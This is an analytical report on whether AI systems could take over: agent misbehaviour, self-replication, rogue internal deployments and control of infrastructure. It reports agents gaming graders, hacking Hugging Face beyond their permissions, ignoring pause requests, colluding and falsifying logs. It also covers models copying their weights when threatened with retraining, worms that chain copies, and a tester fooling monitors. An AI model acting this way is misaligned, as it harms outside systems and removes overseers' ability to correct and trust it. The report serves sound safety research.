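OpenAI brought in investigators from METR and Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

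The agents had little to gain by then. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task within four hours. But they believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had got the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. They therefore spent days looking for a way to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

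The agents were organised as well as persistent. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. This is difficult to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped considering what would help with their own task and had begun collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

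No one at OpenAI had assigned that shared project, so this case comes closest to an accident that produced a new goal. But the project still grew out of the test, because the agents were trying to get credit for their tasks. The agents also did not act as one. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another hesitated for the same reason, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent treated as permission.

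Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the tests.

OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Its investigation also suggests that training played a part. During one of the training runs that contributed to the main model, complex forms of cheating became more common and earned rewards. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI believes it spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Broken tasks and an insecure software store gave the agents a reason and an opportunity to act as they did, but they probably learned much of this behaviour in training. A test by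 Anthropic supports this explanation. In a simplified imitation of the attack, none of eight regular Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version that Anthropic had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it examined, though all those it noticed were small trials. According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They aimed to fool the grader, but false records would mislead a human reader just as well.

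The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI defined the period they would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Even so, one investigator, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it could be the last.

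### Agents that were meant to be online

False information about internet access cannot explain every case. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was deliberately given internet access, but it was again running without its usual safeguards against hacking. The AI Incident Database lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in this incident.

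All of these break-ins happened during tests in which someone had told the model to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But it had already seen milder forms of the same faults, including outside hacking tests. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for price-fixing, which it had previously described as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' login details. Anthropic considers the four incidents more severe than these earlier cases, but not a new kind of failure.

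### Where the purpose came from

Accidents with AI agents can lead to purposeful action. Claude kept going for more than a day in some runs, and OpenAI's agents attacked one system after another for over a week. Nobody involved wanted either to happen, so this step of a takeover does not require malice.

But the agents' purpose came from the tasks Anthropic and OpenAI had given them, not from the accidents. Training had made the agents persistent, and the accident then removed a barrier or made the task impossible to complete honestly. This is good evidence that a small mistake around a capable agent can have much larger effects than the same mistake around ordinary software. It is weaker evidence that a bug could give an agent a harmful aim, because none of these agents started out with the wrong task. ROME could be an exception, if it had an aim at all.

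Sceptics can also fairly point out that models in a hacking exercise are told to attack, and that the companies had switched off their usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. But Anthropic tested its models on simulated engineering tasks that were unrelated to hacking and could not be finished without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Persistence of this kind therefore also occurs outside hacking, and it is not an unavoidable result of greater ability.

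A takeover would require an aim that outlasted the task. Claude's runs show little sign of one, since the model gave up as soon as it was allowed to. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because the one that started the message board passed its work to another with a larger budget, so the project could continue after any one agent's run ended. But activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended at once.

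To test more directly for lasting aims, researchers could offer a whole group of agents the way out that Anthropic offered one model, or tell agents partway through that they had already passed, and see whether they stopped. They could also check whether separate runs of the same model kept pursuing the same unassigned end. For ROME, they could repeat the training with and without examples of mining. Making the tests realistic enough would be hardest, since the newer Claude models did severe harm in Anthropic's simulations only when they said they were in a simulation. OpenAI's agents already had the right answers and carried on because they thought the answers would not count. If agents carried on even when they knew they had passed, that would be much stronger evidence that an accident had left them with a goal of their own.

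## Could an AI copy itself and keep running against its owner's wishes?

An agent with a goal of its own would still stop when its owner switched it off, unless a copy was running somewhere the owner could not reach. OpenAI's agents kept their project going by handing it from one run to the next, but OpenAI could end all of those runs. To keep running against its owner's wishes, a system would need the ability to copy itself to someone else's computer, and something would have to cause it to do so.

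Most experiments measure only whether a model can copy itself, because researchers can tell it to and see how far it gets. This doesn't show whether the model would copy itself without being told. Ability is enough for a worm that someone releases on purpose, because that person intends it to spread. If the cause is a programming error or a learned goal, the system also has to start copying itself without instruction.

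### From separate skills to a whole copy

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four skills: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights off the computer that holds them, setting the model up elsewhere, and keeping it running there for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's measure of the ability to self-replicate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

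A model that can do each part of a job may still fail to finish the job. If a job has eight stages and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it finishes the job only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). RepliBench scored the parts separately, so its scores don't measure how often a model would complete them all in a row.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities. They put an agent in one container, a sealed-off part of a server that works much like a separate computer, and connected it to a second container that ran a website with one security flaw. They prompted the agent to break in and set up a working model there, along with the software that lets a model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

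| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
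| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months and came mostly from models getting better at installing a large piece of software on an unfamiliar machine, which is ordinary engineering work. Very little of it came from better hacking. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run they did not refuse, but they usually failed later, while moving the weights or getting the model to run. Developers would find it hard to hold back the ability to install software without making their models less useful.

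The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. In one sense, then, they were not copying themselves. If Opus 4.6 sets up Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on a new machine, Qwen makes the next attempt, and it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6. A leading model could multiply at its full ability only if it first obtained its own weights, which its developer has strong reasons to guard.

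The results also depend heavily on whether refusals count as failures. If they do, the success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which declined most of its runs and often called the task unauthorised access, falls to 7%, and GPT-5.4's falls to 15%. But whether a model refused depended partly on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training. Refusals are therefore a weak defence against someone who wants to build a worm, though they may matter more when nobody is trying to get round them.

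### A chain of copies

For a worm to keep spreading, each copy must be able to make another. Air and colleagues tested this by letting copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attack new targets with different flaws. The success rate was 19% for the first target, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). But a real copy could keep trying after a failure, and at a 6% success rate it would need about 17 attempts on average to produce a successor.

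In most of these tests, the researchers' software started each new round. When the agents had to start the next round themselves, about 6% of runs by two Qwen models (3 of 48) produced a working copy.

The best-known result comes from a separate demonstration with the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started one agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine and set up a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the start. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy was in working order. This single successful chain shows that such copying is possible, but it can't establish a success rate.

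### Easy targets

The machines in these tests were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. Each also stored a login for the entire machine where the website could reach it, which Air and colleagues say is rare in practice. The agents did not have to search for a target, because the prompt named it. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

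The adaptive worm built at the University of Toronto and its partner institutions had to find its own way through a more varied network. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

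The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found. The paper correctly reports that the worm copied itself to 61.8% of machines (20.4 of 33).

Of the 20.4 machines, only those with a graphics processor could run the language model. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to one of these. Defenders could therefore disable many copies at once by finding the few powerful machines, but they would have to find every one of those machines.

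Guan and colleagues had also planted the vulnerabilities, choosing ones that are common in company networks. The result therefore shows what the worm could do on a badly maintained network, but not how common such networks are. WannaCry gives some idea, since in 2017 it infected hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw for which a fix had been available for months. The Toronto worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model had been trained, using the published warnings about them. Publishing a flaw is meant to help owners repair their machines, but it could also help a worm of this kind if the worm acts before they do.

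### Cheap devices and a forecast

Powerful processors are scarce and expensive, so a worm that depends on them can infect only a limited number of computers. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a small model could copy itself without such processors in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Anthropic, where they work, published the results on 12 October 2026.

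The researchers first tested whether small models could get themselves running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but at 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a word or part of one. At that rate, the model would need about three days to write the 100,000 tokens that a long task might take.

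Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a further experiment that tested the full cycle on a closed network of eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one machine and told it to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models managed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. They did better when they could leave notes for later copies, and success at the setup stage rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

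Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call the date a rough estimate, and in early December it was still a few weeks away. The test is also simplified. Zhou and Freeman expect small models that spread by carrying their own weights to become possible only "soon after" small models pass it, and they give no date.

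Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objects that the experiment did not show what its headline suggests. Anthropic's own software launched the agents, which had been instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. The Dispute Index adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Someone could have stopped that worm by switching off the server.

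Much of this criticism is fair, and Zhou and Freeman had disclosed the main limitations themselves, describing the result as an upper limit on what would happen with real devices. The objection that the agents were ordered to spread is weaker, because the experiment tested whether they could spread, not whether they would choose to. The separate server is the more serious problem, because if the copies can't run the model themselves, shutting down that server stops them all. The TV box experiment showed that a model can run on such devices, and the simulated network showed that a larger one can spread among them, but neither experiment tested both together.

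A worm on cheap devices would also be slow and weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that making each copy would probably take a day or more. She compares such a worm with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes, hijacked by ordinary malware. Together, these devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Air and colleagues used two H100s to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so the whole network would have roughly the computing power used to run 20 such copies.

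### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when prompted to avoid being shut down. Because the researchers supplied that aim in the prompt, the result is better evidence of ability than of a desire to survive, though it is often cited as evidence of the latter. The models also did not have to break into anything. According to Air and colleagues, one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time when given direct access to the target machine.

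Other studies gave models a reason to copy themselves and let them draw the conclusion. Air and colleagues cite three:

- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.
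- Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a cluster of computers and placed them under pressure in their work. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

The study of Claude 3 Opus comes closest to what Omohundro predicted, because the model had something to protect. The behaviour depended heavily on the situation, though, and almost disappeared without the threat of retraining. The cluster experiment is harder to interpret, because starting more copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy work on a cluster. A model might do it for that reason rather than to keep itself running.

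Outside arranged situations like these, there is little evidence that AI systems are inclined to copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the systems' measured ability to do it rose. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. They expect that training agents on longer tasks could create one, for the reasons Omohundro gave, but nobody has yet shown that such training leads agents to copy themselves.

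An agent might also copy itself to finish a task faster, even if it had no goal of surviving. If more computers would help, and training had taught it to work around obstacles, it could spread to other people's machines. Claude and agents from OpenAI have already broken into other people's systems while pursuing a task. An agent that copied itself to speed up a task would probably stop once the task was finished, but until then it could be as hard to remove as one that was trying to survive.

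### Replication in company safety policies

AI companies once treated a model's ability to replicate itself as a reason for stronger protection. Anthropic's original safety policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 of the policy, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that no longer required ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

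The companies thus relaxed these rules while the ability was rising fast. One argument for doing so is that if replication is mostly ordinary engineering, every capable agent will soon be able to do it, and a threshold that every model crosses does little to identify the dangerous ones. It may be better to check whether a model is inclined to escape and whether it can reach its own weights. But a company that stops treating ability as a warning sign depends more on its judgement of inclination, which is much harder to measure. Neither company's policy, old or new, affects what someone does with another developer's open-weight model.

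### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A leading model might not need to leave its developer's data centre to run without permission. It could start extra agents there, on powerful hardware and close to its own weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment of this kind. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored agents.

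METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded in May 2026 that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

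The agents were limited mostly by their skills. They completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, and a system hiding from its owner needs all three.

METR concluded that a motive was plausible, based on cheating and overreach rather than any known attempt to escape. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

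The opportunity depended on monitoring. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But he planned in private notes, and the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read them, as they can usually read a model's reasoning. Wiblin (2026) reports that the same researcher found leading models "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

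This reassurance relied on models needing to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. That was true in early 2026, but newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a hostile model might now reveal less. METR itself expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Events in July 2026 partly supported its assessment. OpenAI's agents pursued their unassigned project for days before anyone understood what was happening, which is close to a small rogue deployment. But they left a lot of evidence and could not continue once OpenAI ended the tests. The agents were trying to get credit for a task rather than to keep running, so the episode did not test how well they would have resisted a shutdown if that had been their aim.

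METR's access had limits too. Any company could have withdrawn silently, and each could remove or disguise its own confidential information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which could show whether agents have improved at the parts they were bad at.

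### What a copy would need to survive

A copy outside its developer's control would face problems that most replication experiments leave out, because they end soon after the copy starts working.

One obstacle is paying for hardware. Air and colleagues estimate that a processor able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. To run continuously, a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and find a provider willing to rent to it. An ordinary freelance programmer can earn that much, so a capable agent may be able to as well. But a provider that discovered its customer was an AI could close the account.

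A copy that steals its computing power doesn't have to pay for it, but it has to stay hidden from the machine's owner. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos needs too many resources for replication to be feasible at present. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B alone take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that transfers of this size are routine in data centres that do AI work, which are also the most likely to have suitable processors. Such a transfer would stand out on a hospital's network, but much less on an AI company's.

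Repairing known flaws reduces the number of machines a copy can enter, and isolating networks from one another limits how far it can spread. Both measures help even when imperfect, because a copy that finds half as many targets needs roughly twice as long to make a successor, which gives defenders more time to remove it. But repairs do little about a copy that is already inside, and they come too late if an agent can exploit a new flaw within days.

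Removal may therefore matter most, since the number of copies falls if defenders delete them faster than they multiply. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a typical delay of 10 days before a company detects an intruder. Even if each copy made only one more, a chain that added a copy every 54 minutes, as in their demonstration, could add about 270 in 10 days (14,400 minutes ÷ 54). This assumes that every attempt succeeds and that suitable targets never run out, conditions far more favourable to the copies than those in the experiments. Still, companies that took the usual time to detect an intruder would be much too slow to contain a worm that worked well.

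Copies on household devices would give defenders more time, because they would spread over days. They would also send large files between devices that rarely communicate. Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the customers affected. But the owner of a hijacked TV box may never notice anything wrong, and many such devices are never repaired. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, but also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

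The devices where a copy could last longest are thus poorly suited to running a capable model. Neglected devices have little computing power, while the processors that a strong model needs are expensive and usually belong to companies with reason to monitor them. A small model might keep running for years on devices that nobody checks, but it would run slowly and could do far less than the systems in METR's assessment. This trade-off would weaken if small models improved or if companies left powerful machines unmonitored.

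## Could software take over physical infrastructure and hold it?

If nobody can remove a copy of an AI system from a TV box, the copy controls the box. Controlling a waterworks is much harder. An intruder can disrupt a waterworks just by stopping a pump, but operating it requires keeping the pumps, valves and chemical doses working together. The intruder has taken over the waterworks only if it can hold it, which means continuing to operate it while the owners try to get it back.

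An intruder can disrupt infrastructure by succeeding once, but to hold it, the intruder has to stop engineers from regaining control every day. As a hypothetical example, if engineers had a 10% chance each day of regaining control of a plant, an intruder would have about a 4% chance of holding it for 30 days (0.9³⁰) and less than a 0.01% chance of holding it for 90. To have an even chance of lasting 90 days, the intruder would have to keep the engineers' daily chance below about 0.8%. In practice, the engineers' chances would probably improve as they learned how the intruder worked.

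### Offices, controllers and operators

A utility usually has at least two networks. Staff use the office network for email, billing and records. The industrial network links the control room to controllers, which are small computers that read sensors and switch equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Companies rarely separate the two completely because managers want production figures from the plant, but a careful company allows only a few restricted connections between them.

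Operators watch the plant on control-room screens and send it commands through the controllers. They can often also work the equipment by hand, or disconnect a controller and replace it. Many plants have protective devices, such as mechanical relief valves, that work without a computer. An intruder in the office network may be able to read the company's email but not move a valve. Even an intruder who can move the valve may be unable to stop an operator from moving it back.

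Some utilities lack these barriers. In 2026 attackers hit the water systems of dozens of small American towns. According to CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), most of these systems had controllers connected directly to the internet with default or weak passwords, so the attackers did not need to go through an office network. There is no evidence that they used AI.

An intruder can also cause a shutdown without reaching the controllers. In 2021, criminals locked the office computers of the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line. The company stopped the flow as a precaution, although the criminals never operated the pipeline.

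### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid and Volt Typhoon

The best evidence on how long an intruder can keep control of physical equipment comes from human attackers working for governments, who had time, money and expertise.

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than usual, but Iran's centrifuges often broke, which probably helped to hide the cause. The plant had about 9,000 centrifuges, so Stuxnet may have destroyed roughly one in nine.

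The three researchers returned to the question in February 2011. They concluded that the worm had slowed Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped the country from stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). They inferred from the limited damage that destroying centrifuges this way might be harder than commonly thought, according to Iran Times. The loss of centrifuges still mattered, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in total.

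Stuxnet shows that software can make machines destroy themselves while their owners look for other causes. It was built for sabotage, though, and Iran kept possession of the plant. Once the Iranians knew about the worm, they could remove it and replace the broken machines.

The attack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 comes closer to a struggle for control. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers broke into three regional power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The three attacks began within half an hour of one another. People outside the companies opened the circuit breakers remotely, then wiped computers and disabled equipment at substations, probably to slow the repairs.

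The companies restored power in one to six hours, according to the lecture notes OT Security Notes (2026). Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which the design of the Ukrainian grid allowed. Repairing the computer systems, however, took months, and CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* notes that the companies still had to work under constraints after power returned.

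A year later, attackers blacked out part of Kyiv. This time a program, rather than people working remotely, sent the commands to the breakers, so the case is a closer parallel to an AI system. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) reports that power was back by 1:05 a.m. on 18 December, just over an hour after it failed. Automation did not help the attackers hold the grid, because the engineers could again work the equipment themselves.

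Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, has stayed inside its targets' networks much longer. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and kept access to some of their office networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case it moved into a control system and could have reached another. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) describes a shift in Chinese activity from spying to preparing for possible disruption in a crisis.

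Volt Typhoon held only access to the networks, though it did so for five years, long enough to meet any definition of holding. It did little inside them except look around and keep its stolen logins current, which helped it stay hidden. Running a water plant against its owners' wishes would have alerted them at once. An AI system could wait in the same way and then attack many utilities together. Engineers would have to restore all of them at the same time, so the disruption could last much longer than in Ukraine, but it would still be disruption rather than lasting control.

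### AI in simulated plants

Tests with AI systems have mostly measured how well they can break in. In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory estimated that rebuilding an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had given Claude ready-made tools, and when one failed, Claude found another way to continue.

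The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harder test called Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial site. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

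AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also made the task easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

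By October 2026, models were doing better in at least one laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial part in just over 16 minutes. This is good evidence that a model can move quickly from an office network into a plant's systems, but it doesn't show how long the model could then keep engineers from restoring the plant. A laboratory could test that by having a team of operators try to regain control.

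Other results from the same month were less consistent. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, without carrying them out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts, but three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced did so in only 18% to 32%. The best American open-weight model succeeded 5% of the time and the best foreign one 36%. Frenos did not name the models. It gave them information about their targets. It also used simple software to guide them, so better software might have raised the scores.

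Sabin adds that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An AI system trying to keep a plant running would therefore have to avoid mistakes that would not hinder one trying to break it.

### AI in real attacks

Real attackers had less success with industrial equipment than the models had in laboratories. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against nine Mexican government bodies, including a municipal water utility. The industrial security company Dragos investigated the attack on the utility. Its *AI in the Breach* found that Claude had done most of the technical work and that the attacker had tried to move from the office network into the industrial one. The attempt failed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*.

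CBINEWS reports that in July 2026 attackers using open-source AI agents broke into at least seven energy companies and stole data and logins. The next month the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers were using AI-written programs against controllers in American power, water, chemical and food plants. The NSA called the threat active, but most of what the agencies had seen was scouting and testing. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* (Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI) distinguishes such activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

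Many attackers who reach the machinery do not know what to do with it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky describe many such attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy" in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). At one food plant, an intruder changed the login for the central controller and locked the operators out of it. Although this kept the operators out, changing a password requires no understanding of how the plant makes food, and there is no sign that the intruder could have run the plant.

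AI may supply the missing knowledge. According to CBINEWS, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that very few people used to understand industrial systems, which protected them, but that attackers can now have an agent learn the systems for them. If he is right, one of the main obstacles to operating a plant is disappearing. Attackers would still need a way to keep the plant's staff away from the valves.

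### More flaws, and more of them exploited

Researchers are also finding flaws in software much faster than before. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws by 13 November 2026. A separate count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025. According to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with the help of AI. That seems to be a judgement rather than a count, since the firm's report on the first half of the year identified only 1,061 flaws found with AI tools.

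Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers exploited 495 flaws for the first time in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. But if those shares held for each full year's count, the number of exploited flaws would still rise from about 900 (1.9% of 48,150) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,222).

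These figures cover all kinds of software, and attackers who exploit a flaw usually commit theft or extortion rather than take control of equipment. The figures may also matter less to waterworks than to offices, because an intruder has little need for new flaws where old ones remain open. Utilities are slow to fix industrial systems because testing and upgrading them can interrupt service. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, said that the attackers who hit American water systems had used weaknesses known for years, according to CBINEWS.

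### The argument from dependence

People provide nearly all the electricity, cooling and repairs that an AI system's machines need. Sceptics conclude that no AI system could hold infrastructure for long against people's wishes, because people could stop it by refusing to work.

Electricity would run out first. Data centres have backup generators, but often with only enough fuel on site for a day or two. The grid that supplies them needs constant physical work. The 2003 blackout began to spread because nobody had cut back some trees. Processors would last longer. If 5% failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years (0.95¹⁰). But making new ones takes factories and suppliers in many countries.

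The argument is very strong for the case of an AI system that tries to hold a grid by force while driving its workers away. It also gives any system with a long-term goal a reason not to destroy the grid, because doing so would shut the system down too. The argument is less convincing over shorter periods, since an AI system could hold a single data centre for months without making a processor, as long as somebody kept the power on.

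### Money, persuasion and institutions

The main reply to the argument from dependence is that an AI system could need people's work without needing their consent. Dictators depend on soldiers, farmers and engineers, and often stay in power for decades. Most workers at a power station have never met its owners. They might go on repairing turbines without knowing that an AI system was in charge and was paying their wages through an ordinary company.

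This kind of control would avoid the Ukrainian attackers' problems, because nobody would drive to the substations to undo it. But it depends on banks, courts and contracts, and each gives people a way to take control back. A court can freeze a company's accounts much more easily than engineers can remove a worm from a million devices. Control through money would therefore last only while it stayed hidden or while the people who could end it chose not to.

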